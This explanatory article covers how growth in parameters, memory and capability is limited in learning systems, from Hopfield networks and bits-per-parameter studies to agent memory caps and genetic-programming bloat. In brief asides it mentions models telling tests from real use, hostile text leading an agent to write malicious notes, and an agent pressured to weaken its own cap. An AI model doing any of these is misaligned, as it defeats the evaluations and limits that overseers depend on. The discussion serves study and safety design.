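# Limiting the growth of parameters, memory and capability in learning systems

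## What grows in a learning system, and what counts as a limit

A learning system is anything that changes its behaviour in response to experience, such as a spam filter, a chatbot or an animal's brain. It can grow by gaining parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), by storing more of what it has encountered, or by becoming able to do more. Researchers have proposed ways to limit each kind of growth, whether to save money, make learning more reliable or improve safety. Limiting one kind often does not limit the others, so the three need separate names.

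In an AI agent, parameters, memory and capability change in different ways. An agent is a language model (a network trained on text to produce more text) joined to software that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps. Suppose a small firm sets one to maintain its website. The model's developer fixed the parameters at release, and the agent's work does not change them. Each day, though, the agent writes notes for its own later use, such as which command builds the site, which bug came back and how the owner likes dates written. After a year it has thousands of notes. Its abilities increase suddenly when the firm gives it a web browser to test its pages, and again when the developer ships a retrained model.

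### Parameters and training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the first unit influences the second. Weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters.

Training starts from random weights. The algorithm gives the network an example, such as a sentence with the last word hidden, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A score called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the right answer. The algorithm then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of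 specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model with examples from a chosen field, or with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

Training changes the values of a network's parameters but not their number, which the designers chose when they laid out the network. To get more parameters, developers can build a larger successor or attach extra modules to a finished model. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) classes the second approach as external parametric memory. The new modules hold new knowledge, and the original weights stay unchanged. A self-modifying learner, which can change its own design, can also change the number of its parameters.

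### Where memory sits

Memory is whatever a system retains from what it has encountered. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey comparing human and machine memory, divides the memory of language models into three types by where it is stored. The firm's agent uses all three.

Some of an agent's memory is stored in its parameters. The agent knows what a web server is because training encoded patterns from a vast body of text in its weights. No single weight holds that fact, so nobody can look it up or delete it like a file. This memory also stops changing when training ends. Updating it requires more training, which costs money and risks catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier skills when a network learns something new.

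A second part is the context window, the text the model is reading, which includes the owner's request, the files it has opened and its own reply so far. The model keeps intermediate results for each token (a word or a piece of one) in a key-value cache, so this memory grows during the session. Liang and colleagues note that the newest models accept millions of tokens, but that processing so many is expensive and models tend to neglect material in the middle of a long text. The context is lost when the session ends.

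The notes are external memory, which *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines as anything that stores knowledge and past experience outside the model's parameters or state. A person can open, correct and delete them, and they can accumulate without any retraining. But a note affects what the agent does only once the agent copies it into the context, and the context and the external memory can have quite different limits. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, keeps an index of its notes along with more detailed files. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session begins by loading the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, and the agent opens the detailed files when it needs them. This threshold limits what the agent reads at the start of a session, but the stored notes can keep growing.

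### Capability, and two senses of capacity

Capability is what a system can do, measured by its success on tasks. It depends on the model, tools, notes and computing time together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the improvement since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation while a model works on an answer, whereas earlier gains came largely from larger models and longer initial training. So capability can rise without an increase in the parameter count.

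Capability is also the hardest of the three quantities to measure, which makes it hard to cap directly. An engineer can count parameters exactly and measure a store of notes in bytes, but can only sample capability through tests, which can overstate or understate it. The same assessment describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better on tests than in real work. It also reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from actual use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

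Capacity is a different thing, and the literature uses the word in two senses.

The first is storage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define the capacity of a training procedure L as

Capacity(L) = max over X of mem(X, L(X)).

Here X is a source of data, L(X) is the model that results from training on it, and mem is the number of bits by which having the model shortens the shortest possible description of the data. The maximum runs over all possible sources of data. Morris and colleagues separate stored data from general skill, since a model that has learned to add can answer a sum it has not stored.

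The second sense concerns how many different functions a model family can express. For example, a simple family of rules splits the number line at one point and answers "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Such a rule can pick out everything above 5, but not only the numbers between 3 and 5. A family that allows ten cutting points can pick out both, along with many other sets. A common measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way.

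Neither sense is the same as capability. A network with random weights belongs to a family with all the capacity its design allows, but it can do nothing useful. The two senses also differ from each other. The agent's notes add no room to its parameters, yet Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, count adding retrieval memories among the changes that enlarge the set of functions a system can express.

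### Forms a limit can take

The mildest form is a penalty, a cost charged for size. During training the designer replaces the plain error with

total cost = error + λ × size,

where size might be the number of weights that are not zero, and λ is a price that the designer picks. The training algorithm does the enforcing, simply by minimising the total. With λ at 0.01, ten extra weights survive only if together they cut the error by more than 0.1. If they do, the system grows. A penalty discourages growth without forbidding it, and where growth pays well enough the penalty alone will not stop it.

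A hard cap is a ceiling that the system may not exceed. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes an example. The company hosts "memory stores" for agents, each a collection of text documents, and a store holds at most 10,000 memories. Once it is full, the agent can still read and edit old memories but cannot add new ones. The platform enforces the cap, so the cap does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

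That cap applies to each store, and a developer can attach eight stores to one session, which puts 80,000 memories within reach at once. Anthropic also suggests attaching a fresh store when an old one has outgrown its purpose. The agent cannot raise the cap, but Anthropic can. An earlier version of its *Using agent memory* limited a store to 2,000 memories of at most 100 kilobytes each, or about 200 megabytes, and the company has since raised the number of memories fivefold, to 10,000.

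Enforcement can also depend on a developer who may never set it up. In the design described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model only requests file operations, and the developer's application carries them out. Anthropic advises developers to cap file sizes and delete files that have gone unread for a long time. If a developer does neither, the model still has an instruction to keep its directory organised, but this is much weaker than a check in code. For Claude Code, Anthropic describes both the user's standing instructions and the agent's notes as "context, not enforced configuration", and recommends a separate program for anything that must be blocked whatever the model decides.

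Removal lets a system grow and cuts it back later. Engineers prune a network by deleting parameters or units, and they evict items from a memory to get back under a budget. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or skill. Brains do something similar in synaptic pruning, when they eliminate connections between neurons, mainly during development. In artificial systems, engineers measure how much they removed and what the system can still do. Whoever runs the removal enforces the limit, so the system's size at any moment depends on how often they run it. Deletion may also be less complete than it looks. When someone deletes a memory from a hosted store, Anthropic keeps its past versions as an audit trail, ordinarily for 30 days from when each was written.

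The remaining form is replacement within a fixed budget, where old material must be removed before new material can be added. MemoryLLM, one design that Liang and colleagues describe, keeps a fixed-size pool of memory inside the model and balances new knowledge against old within it. Because the design itself prevents the pool from growing, the useful measure is how much of the old material survives.

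Consolidation condenses many stored items into a shorter summary or rule, which can limit the growth of memory but doesn't always. For example, Anthropic offers "dreaming" sessions that condense a fragmented store into a new one and keep the original, so total storage rises until someone deletes the original.

### Why people want limits, and how to judge them

The usual reason for limiting growth is cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), the cost of running a model rises with the square of the length of its context, so ten times the text would cost about a hundred times as much to process. The firm can store its agent's notes on a disk for almost nothing, but having the agent read them all every morning would be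 expensive.

Learning reliably from limited data also requires a limit. If a learner can choose among a huge number of rules and has seen few examples, some rule will fit those examples by luck and fail on the next one. Wang and colleagues apply this old concern to agents that alter themselves. Their example is a coding agent that adds memories, templates and tools, and keeps each change that helps it pass the visible tests. Each change looks justified, but the range of programs the agent can reach may grow faster than the evidence for choosing among them. The limit has to apply to capacity in the expressive sense, and cover everything the agent could turn itself into, taken together.

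The third reason for limits is safety, and the target is usually capability. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed limiting capability through hardware, by holding an AI's processing to roughly human speed and its storage far below the paper's upper estimate for the human brain. Stored memory also carries a danger that has little to do with its size. Anthropic warns that hostile text from outside could lead an agent to write malicious notes, which later sessions would read as trusted. Its remedy is to restrict who can write to a store.

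These reasons concern different quantities, so a method can serve one of them well and be useless for another. One way to compare methods is to ask whether the quantity stays bounded. The answer depends on the unit (items or bytes), on the scope (one store or all of them) and on who can change the rule. A bound is harder to guarantee when the system can edit its own limits. Wang and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on protecting the rule that enforces the cap, since an agent that gains from growth may face pressure to weaken that rule.

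The other question is whether limiting the quantity also limits capability. An engineer who shrinks a network to save money hopes it doesn't, while someone who restricts memory for safety relies on it doing so. The firm's agent partly answers the question for parameters, since it could do new work once it got a browser, even though its parameter count stayed where the developer had set it.

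## How much a fixed store can hold

A learner with a fixed number of parameters can keep receiving new material after its store is full. Depending on how it stores that material, it may then lose all its memories together, lose the oldest first, or lose individual items and keep only what they have in common. Physicists studied the first two outcomes in small neural network models in the 1980s, decades before anyone measured how much a language model stores.

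### The Hopfield network and its collapse

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. It has n neurons, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and every neuron connects to every other. A pattern is a list of n such values, for instance the black and white dots of a small picture. Storing a pattern changes every connection by one step, upwards if the two neurons it joins have the same value in the pattern and downwards if they differ. After P patterns, the weight between neurons i and j is

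w(i, j) = (1/n) × the sum of x(i)·x(j) over all P patterns,

where x(i) is the value of neuron i in a pattern. To get a pattern back, a user sets the neurons to a damaged copy of it. Each neuron then adds up the values of the others, multiplied by the connecting weights, and switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. The neurons repeat this until nothing changes, and if the store is not too full they come to rest at or very near the stored pattern.

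Interference between patterns sets the limit. When the network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern pushes each neuron in the right direction with strength 1. The other patterns together add a random disturbance, typically of size √(P/n) for P random patterns and n neurons. With 1,000 neurons and 10 patterns, the disturbance is about 0.1 and almost never flips a neuron. With 138 patterns, it is about 0.37, enough to flip roughly 4 neurons in every 1,000. Each flipped neuron then passes a wrong value to all the others, which adds to the disturbance. Up to about 0.138 patterns per neuron, the errors die out and the network settles very close to the stored pattern. Beyond that point, the errors multiply and the network ends in a state that barely resembles the pattern.

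Every pattern was stored in the weights with equal strength, so the disturbance affects them all equally. A network of 1,000 neurons can recall about 138 random patterns, but if it stores 200, it loses all of them, including the first 138. Even at its best, the network holds only a little more than a quarter of a bit per connection, because the 138 patterns contain 138,000 bits spread over about 500,000 connections.

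### Why bounded synapses forget

Each Hopfield weight is a running total, so its possible range widens with every pattern, which no brain or chip can accommodate indefinitely. Fusi (2017), in *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory*, recounts how this problem was discovered around 1990, when a team led by the physicist Daniel Amit tried to build such a network in an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so fast that the chip could store practically nothing. Theorists in the 1980s had ignored the limits on a connection's strength. Those limits are tight in real synapses, for which Fusi cites an estimate of at most 26 distinguishable strengths.

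Giorgio Parisi had already analysed bounded weights in 1986, as had Jean-Pierre Nadal and colleagues. Nadal's group compared such a network to a palimpsest, a parchment that scribes scraped and wrote on again. Suppose a synapse can take strengths from −10 to 10 and stands at 10. A new pattern that calls for an increase has no effect on it, while one that calls for a decrease moves it to 9 and cancels a step that some earlier pattern made. Over time, the synapses reflect mainly recent patterns. The total disturbance stops growing, so the network never collapses, but each memory fades as others arrive.

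How fast it fades depends on the synapse. Fusi tracks one memory by the overlap between the changes it made and the present weights, divided by the noise from all other memories. Once this ratio drops below some threshold, the memory is lost. For a synapse with only two strengths, let q be the probability that an experience switches it. Leaving out constants, the ratio after t further memories is

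q × √N × e^(−qt),

where N is the number of independent synapses (in a Hopfield network, roughly those onto a single neuron). With q near 1 a new memory is vivid, but the ratio falls to 1 after only about half the natural logarithm of N. That is 7 memories for a million synapses. Making q as small as 1/√N stretches the lifetime to the order of √N, about 1,000, but then a new memory is barely readable even at the moment of storage. Theorists call this the trade-off between plasticity and stability.

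Giving each synapse more possible strengths has a limited benefit. Stefano Fusi and Larry Abbott showed in 2007 that m levels multiply the memory lifetime by at most m², and that the lifetime still grows only with the logarithm of N. Parisi's network avoids this logarithmic limit, but its range of strengths has to be of order √N, so the number of levels must increase as the network grows.

Another remedy is to make the synapse more complicated. In the cascade model, which Fusi and colleagues proposed in 2005, q depends on the synapse's own history, so some synapses change more easily than others. In 2016, Marcus Benna and Fusi gave each synapse a chain of hidden variables. The first is the working strength, which a new memory changes at once. Each of the others drifts towards the average of its neighbours, as water levels even out between connected tanks, and variables further along the chain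 drift more slowly. The change spreads gradually to the slow variables, which later pull the first one back towards its old value. The chain needs only about log N variables.

The last column of this table, calculated from Fusi's scaling formulas, shows how much longer memories last when N rises from 1 million to 100 million.

| Synapse | How the memory signal decays | Lifetime grows as | Gain from 100 times the synapses |
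|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded (Hopfield) | Constant, but noise keeps growing | N | 100 times |
| Bounded, about √N levels (Parisi) | Exponentially, but very slowly | N | 100 times, with 10 times the levels |
| Two levels, fast | Exponentially | log N | One third |
| Two levels, slow | Exponentially | √N | 10 times |
| m levels (Fusi and Abbott) | Exponentially | m² log N | One third |
| Cascade | As 1/t | √N / log N | 7.5 times |
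| Hidden chain (Benna and Fusi) | As 1/√t | N / log N | 75 times |

These results apply to random, unrelated memories and assume an ideal observer who can read every synapse directly. A real circuit may recover less. Fusi also reports that the Benna–Fusi synapse is sensitive to an imbalance between strengthening and weakening, which lowers the whole curve. Still, two networks with the same number of connections can differ enormously in how long they remember. The number of connections alone is therefore a poor measure of what a system retains, which matters for anyone who wants to limit memory by limiting size.

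### Bits per parameter in language models

A language model's weights can also hold only a limited amount of information, because a computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits, often 16. The measured capacity per weight is far below that limit.

For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used software to write short English biographies of up to 10 million invented people, then trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on them. Each person had a name and randomly chosen details such as a birth date, birth city, university and employer. The details contained about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. From each model's accuracy on the names and details, the researchers calculated the fewest bits it must be storing. When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3.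 With 100 appearances, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Depth, width and the choice among common designs made little difference at 1,000 appearances.

Worthless text in the training data can greatly reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of worthless text with one part of useful text, the model's capacity for useful facts it had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. When they put a marker in front of the useful text, such as the name of a trusted website, capacity fell by only a factor of 2.

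Morris and colleagues, whose definition of storage capacity the previous section gave, used random strings instead of language. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. The strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can reduce the number of bits needed to describe them only by storing information about them. As the datasets grew, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter.

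The two results differ partly because they measure different things. A model trained on biographies also has to use parameters to learn how English sentences work, which doesn't add to the count of facts. With random strings, every token counts. Repetition probably matters as well. Morris and colleagues gave each model about 2 billion presentations in total, or around 500 per string for a dataset of 4 million strings and 250 for one of 8 million. The model they examined ended about a fifth below its plateau on the smaller dataset and nearly a half below on the larger, and they expected more training to close the gap. Both results are best read as the amount a given training run stored, and Morris and colleagues call theirs a lower bound on what the network could hold.

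Numerical precision affects a model's capacity less than file size suggests. When Morris et al. doubled the bits per weight from 16 to 32, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li compressed models after training. At 8 bits per weight the models kept their facts, but at 4 bits capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. An engineer can therefore halve the size of a 16-bit model file and lose almost none of its stored facts.

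Most figures from 2026 are at or below the older ones. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest model that could memorise a set of random facts without error. They tuned the training far more thoroughly than earlier groups had and showed each fact up to 40,000 times. They found that the number of facts grows exponentially with the model's width, meaning the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. This result does not rule out a fixed rate of storage per parameter, because it leaves out the embedding table, which holds one such list for every person, place or relation in the data. For the largest set of 49,920 facts, the smallest model that succeeded had 4,617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 inside it. Counting all parameters, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter at their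 six largest sizes, very near Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

Other estimates are lower. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, estimated 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random sequences of zeros and ones. They counted a sequence only when the model predicted at least 90% of its digits, and they showed rare sequences far less often than common ones. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), whose test follows the random-data design of Morris and colleagues, reports about 0.78 bits per parameter.

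*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a finished model, and treats its estimates as lower bounds. The working range is still the 2 to 4 bits that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) draws from the two earlier studies, but the lower results show how much the number depends on the training and on the counting rule.

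A model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) at 2 bits per parameter, or 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) at 3.6 bits per parameter. The model itself takes up 16 gigabytes on disk at 16 bits per weight. Two gigabytes would hold the details of about 336 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, and they believe a slightly smaller model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Both rates come from much smaller models, so applying them at this size is an extrapolation.

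The store is nevertheless tiny beside the training data. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, that model has only one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. This is far too much data by Hopfield's standard, yet the model works because ordinary text has patterns that random strings lack. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. Past that point they stored less about each passage, and their predictions on new text improved. One explanation the researchers offer is that a full model has to share information between examples, which pushes it towards general rules. Performance can therefore improve even when storage is limited.

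That benefit depends on mixing the old and new material together. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on one set of random sequences, then on another. The models learned the second set faster than the first, but by the end they had lost the first. The largest one-layer model memorised some new sequences after seeing them once. Training had made the models faster at storing new sequences without increasing how much they could hold, so they also overwrote old sequences faster.

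### Learning many tasks in one pass

Perhaps a cleverer learner could take in one task after another within a fixed memory and lose nothing. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, proved that in the worst case it cannot. Their learner meets a sequence of tasks, each a source of labelled examples, and must end with one function that labels examples from every task correctly, apart from a small share of errors. It may draw as many examples as it likes while a task lasts. Only the bits it carries forward count. The result uses these quantities:

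- k is the number of tasks.
- d is the VC dimension of the family of rules that the labels can follow, up to a constant factor.
- b is the number of bits needed to write down one example.
- ε is the largest error rate allowed on any task.

For ε of at most 0.01, there are families of rules for which every learner that sees the tasks once, and succeeds with 99% probability, needs memory of order

k × d × b / ε.

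Learning one task takes about d/ε examples of b bits each, so this is roughly the memory needed to keep a full training set for every task. The setting guarantees that a single rule in the family fits all the tasks perfectly, and writing that rule down takes only about d × b bits. Yet a learner that sees each task once cannot count on finding the rule without storing far more along the way. The bound covers everything the learner carries forward, so moving material into an outside store of notes does not help.

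The proof treats the learner's memory as a message between people. Suppose Alice holds the early tasks and Bob holds the last one. Alice runs the learner on her tasks and sends Bob the contents of its memory, and he continues from there. If the problem can't be solved with short messages, it can't be solved by a learner with little memory either. With only two people, however, a short message is enough. Alice sends a rule that fits her tasks, in about d × b bits, and Bob uses his own labels for any example in his task and Alice's rule for everything else. His combined function may be enormous, but its length doesn't count as communication.

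Chen and colleagues closed this gap by adding Charlie, who receives a message from Bob and has to label one test example, so the final function also has to fit into a message. In the simplest version, Alice holds one secret item from a list of B items, labelled "yes". Bob holds half of the list, all labelled "no", and Alice's item is not among them. Charlie gets either Alice's item or one of Bob's, with equal probability, and has to give its label. Either Alice tells Bob something substantial about her item, or Bob has to describe his half of the list to Charlie, which takes a number of bits proportional to B.

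The full argument uses k × d copies of this puzzle and sets B to k × d. Alice does not know which copy Charlie's question will be about, so a short message from her contains almost no information about that copy. Bob must then send about k × d bits, so either Alice or Bob sends a long message. To bring in b, the proof replaces the items with lines on a large grid, so that a useful hint about one of them takes a number of bits proportional to b. Splitting the tasks into about k/ε parts instead of k gives the factor 1/ε.

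Repeated passes change the result. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that goes through the whole sequence c times and, for ε of at most 0.1, needs memory of order

(k/ε)^(2/c) × d × b,

multiplied by terms that grow with c and the logarithm of k/ε. Take 1,000 tasks and an error rate of 0.1, so that k/ε is 10,000. The leading factor is then 100 at four passes and 10 at eight. With about 37 passes, only d × b and logarithmic terms remain. At an error rate of 0.01, where the one-pass bound also applies, that bound is of order 100,000 × d × b, while the leading factor for four passes is about 316.

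The algorithm saves memory by fetching examples again when it needs them. On each pass it trains a rough classifier on a small sample, then gives more weight to the examples that the classifiers so far got wrong. On the next pass it draws fresh examples and accepts each one with a probability that reproduces the weighting, so it doesn't need to store a list of weights. The final output is a vote among the classifiers, which can be a function outside the original family of rules. The memory saving depends on this freedom, because for some families a learner that must answer with a single rule from the family still needs memory of roughly kdb/(c³ε). Here a richer set of possible functions reduces the memory required, so limiting expressive capacity could increase it.

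Repeated passes also require the old tasks to come back. Chen and colleagues give the example of robots and self-driving cars, which often return to similar surroundings. A learner that meets each task only once would have to save examples for replay, which would count towards its memory.

The one-pass bound is a worst case, so it shows that some families of rules require this much memory, but not that all do. In the construction behind it, the details of each task are independent, so learning one task doesn't help in remembering another. Real tasks often overlap, and methods that reuse a fixed set of parameters depend on that overlap. Basareh and colleagues offer small-scale evidence that structure saves space. Some of their datasets contained symmetric facts (if Ann is Ben's sibling, Ben is Ann's) or facts that followed from two others, and with 360 or more facts, these datasets fitted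 into smaller models than random facts did. But when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the structured facts needed models just as wide as the random ones.

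## Penalties and ceilings on a learner's own growth

The networks in the previous section had a fixed size set by their designers. Other learners can change their own structure by lengthening a program, adding a rule or rewriting code, and they tend to grow even when growth brings no benefit. Researchers in two separate fields encountered this problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Their remedies, a penalty on size and a test that each addition must pass, also apply to agents that edit their own prompts and tools.

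### Bloat in genetic programming

Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza set out in a 1992 book, searches for a program by imitating natural selection. It starts with a population of small random programs, each built as a tree of operations, and scores each program's fitness on a set of test cases. Fitter programs are more likely to become parents. An operation called crossover then makes a child by replacing a random branch of one parent with a random branch from another.

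Over the generations, programs become fitter but also larger. In the early 1990s researchers noticed that the average program stayed about the same length for a while and then grew rapidly, with no matching gain in fitness. They called this bloat. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) gives the usual definition, "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". Some growth is useful, because the random programs at the start are often too small to solve the problem. Bloat is the growth beyond that, and it makes programs slow to run, hard to read and sometimes worse on new cases.

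*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) studied program growth on tasks including the six-input multiplexer, in which two binary inputs select which of the other four the program must copy to its output. Programs kept growing after one of them solved the task perfectly, and even after every program in the population had the same fitness. Except in one separate set of runs, every run ended because the programs reached a hard limit of a million nodes. When selection was switched off for many generations, average size drifted up and down at random.

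Theorists have proposed several causes of bloat, which can operate together. One is that bloated programs contain a lot of inactive code, which protects them from harmful changes. This code either never runs or produces a result that the program throws away. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites several studies in which crossover harmed a program more often than it helped. If nine tenths of a tree is inactive, most random cuts do no damage, so the tree's children usually work as well as it did. However, this also means that crossover rarely improves the program.

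Terence Soule and James Foster pointed out in 1998 that inactive code tends to lie in small branches near the tips of the tree. When crossover removes one of these branches, the child's fitness stays the same, but the branch that replaces it is larger on average. Children that are exactly as fit as their parents therefore tend to be bigger.

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argue that a search that wanders among equally fit programs will drift towards long ones, because most programs with any given fitness are long. There are vastly more long programs than short ones, and beyond a certain length, the share of programs that behave in a given way hardly changes as programs get longer.

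The most recent of these explanations, which Stephen Dignum and Poli published in 2007, attributes growth to the spread of program sizes. Crossover removes as much material as it adds on average, so by itself it doesn't change the mean size. But it produces many tiny programs, often with a single node, that can't solve anything of interest. Selection discards them, which raises the average size of the parents, and the next round of crossover produces more tiny programs to discard.

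All of these explanations rely on selection for fitness alone, with no reward for size. Walter Tackett found in 1994 that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection, and did not bloat when selection ignored fitness. Growth can, however, stay limited even with no control on size. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) analysed a much simpler system, which keeps one program at a time and changes it by mutation alone, without the crossover that several of the explanations above depend on. It proved that, on two artificial problems, the program exceeds the size it needs by at most a polylogarithmic factor.

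### Putting a price on program size

The simplest remedy is a ceiling on program size or depth. Many implementations enforce it by replacing any oversized child with an unaltered copy of a parent. Parents close to the limit produce oversized children most often, so they get copied most often, and the population fills up with programs just under the limit. Giving oversized children a fitness of zero or repeating the crossover avoids this. The ceiling must also be high enough to allow a solution. One rule of thumb is to set it 50% to 200% above the estimated size of the smallest program that could work.

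The usual penalty is parsimony pressure, which replaces the fitness f of a program with

adjusted fitness = f − c × size,

where c is the price of one node. This is the same kind of penalty as the λ in the first section, and choosing the price is just as awkward. If c is too small, programs still bloat. If it is too large, selection cares about little except size, and the population shrinks to tiny, useless programs. A good value for one problem may be a bad one for the next, and the right value can change during a run. A milder rule, which *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* also describes, uses size only to break ties between equally fit programs.

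Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, found a way to calculate c. Crossover does not change the mean size on average, so any expected change must come from selection. If each program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, then

expected change in mean size = Cov(size, f) / mean fitness.

The covariance, Cov, is positive when bigger programs tend to be fitter. Putting the adjusted fitness in place of f turns the numerator into Cov(size, f) − c × Var(size), where Var is the variance of the sizes. This is zero when

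c = Cov(size, f) / Var(size).

In an example population of four programs with an average size of 25 nodes, the covariance of size and fitness is 27.5 and the variance of size is 125, so c is 0.22.

| Size | Fitness | Chance of being chosen | Adjusted fitness | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 14% | 1.8 | 30% |
| 20 | 6 | 21% | 1.6 | 27% |
| 30 | 7 | 25% | 0.4 | 7% |
| 40 | 11 | 39% | 2.2 | 37% |

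The penalty keeps the next generation's expected average size at 25 nodes, where it would otherwise rise to 28.9. The largest program is still the most likely parent because it is fitter than its size would predict. The 30-node program has almost no chance of being chosen because it is less fit than its size would predict. The value c is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size, so the penalty removes only the part of fitness that size predicts.

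The system must recalculate c every generation. Poli and McPhee report tight control of average size, including in runs where the target rose and fell. On the six-input multiplexer, one version held the average near 150 nodes for 500 generations.

The covariant penalty works almost like a ceiling on average program length. Under a fixed penalty, programs can grow wherever the gain in fitness is large enough to outweigh it. The covariant penalty rises with the fitness benefit of added length, so growth brings no net advantage on average, and the penalty discourages useful growth as strongly as bloat. When a problem needs longer programs, someone has to raise the target length.

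### Rules that cost more than they save

Researchers had a similar problem with rules learned by planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The learning component of PRODIGY, a 1980s planner, analysed why a choice had succeeded or failed and turned the explanation into a control rule. Such a rule might reject a certain kind of move in similar situations, helping the planner avoid a dead end.

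At each step, though, PRODIGY had to test its rules against the current situation, and testing took longer as the library grew. Steven Minton and others noticed that learning could make the planner slower, which became known as the utility problem. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, stated that applying a library's rules must save more time in total than is spent checking whether they apply.

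For a single rule, Minton's test is

utility = average saving × frequency of use − average matching cost.

Suppose a rule takes 15 milliseconds to test, applies in 5% of the situations in which the planner tests it, and saves 200 milliseconds each time it applies. It saves an average of 10 milliseconds per test, which is less than the test takes, so the planner should discard it. If it applied 10% of the time, it would save an average of 20 milliseconds per test, and the planner should keep it. A correct rule can therefore slow the planner down even if it saves a lot of time when it applies. PRODIGY estimated each rule's test time, savings and frequency of application from its training problems.

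A rule's value depends on which rules the planner already has. Two rules might cut off the same dead end. Each is worth having alone, but once the planner has one, the other only adds the time needed to check whether it applies. *COMPOSER* therefore defines a rule's utility relative to a particular planner. The learning system it describes, which was designed to remedy deficiencies in PRODIGY's method, adopts a rule only if the rule is highly likely to improve the planner's performance.

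A different remedy limits how much computation each rule can require. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes a way to learn rules for Soar, another problem-solving system, so that using a rule provably takes no more computation than the problem solving it replaces. This deals with individual rules that are very slow to match, but it does not by itself limit how many rules the system accumulates. Minton's test does not limit the number either, since it lets the library grow as long as each new rule saves more computation than it adds.

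### Skills and code in language-model agents

Agents built on language models can grow in similar ways. Wang and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025. It repeatedly edits its own code and has made gains on benchmarks, but there is no proof that a given edit is an improvement.

Minton's calculation also works with tokens in place of milliseconds. Suppose an agent has written a 400-token description of a skill and loads it in every session. The skill saves 4,000 tokens of trial and error, but only one session in twenty needs it. The agent uses 400 tokens per session to save an average of 200, so it would do better without the skill. If it instead loads only a 20-token title and opens the full description when needed, average use falls to 40 tokens and the skill is worth keeping. An index of this kind, like the one Claude Code keeps for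 its notes, lets an agent keep a much larger library before the library uses more tokens than it saves.

A count of tokens does not include the mistakes that skills can cause. An irrelevant skill may mislead the model, and a skill that passed the agent's tests by luck may fail in real use. Wang and colleagues' theory deals with how the second risk grows with the number of edits the agent could have tried. Their paper is purely mathematical and does not measure how fast any agent's skills or code grow.

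### When growth outruns the evidence

The theory measures capacity by the VC dimension, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with polynomials. A learner labels each number between −1 and 1 "yes" if a polynomial of that number is positive, and "no" otherwise. A straight line (degree 1) crosses zero at most once. It can give any two points any labels, but it can't label three points "yes, no, yes", because that takes two crossings, so straight lines have a VC dimension of 2. Polynomials of degree d cross zero at most d times and have a VC dimension of d + 1.

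The learner in this example can modify itself by switching to a different training method, which changes how it searches the family but not which rules the family contains. It can also raise the degree by one, which enlarges the family. Suppose it raises the degree whenever that helps it fit its 20 training examples. At degree 19 it can fit them all perfectly, even if the labels are random. Each increase seems justified because it improves the fit, but the final perfect score gives no information about new examples, since the learner could have achieved it with any labels.

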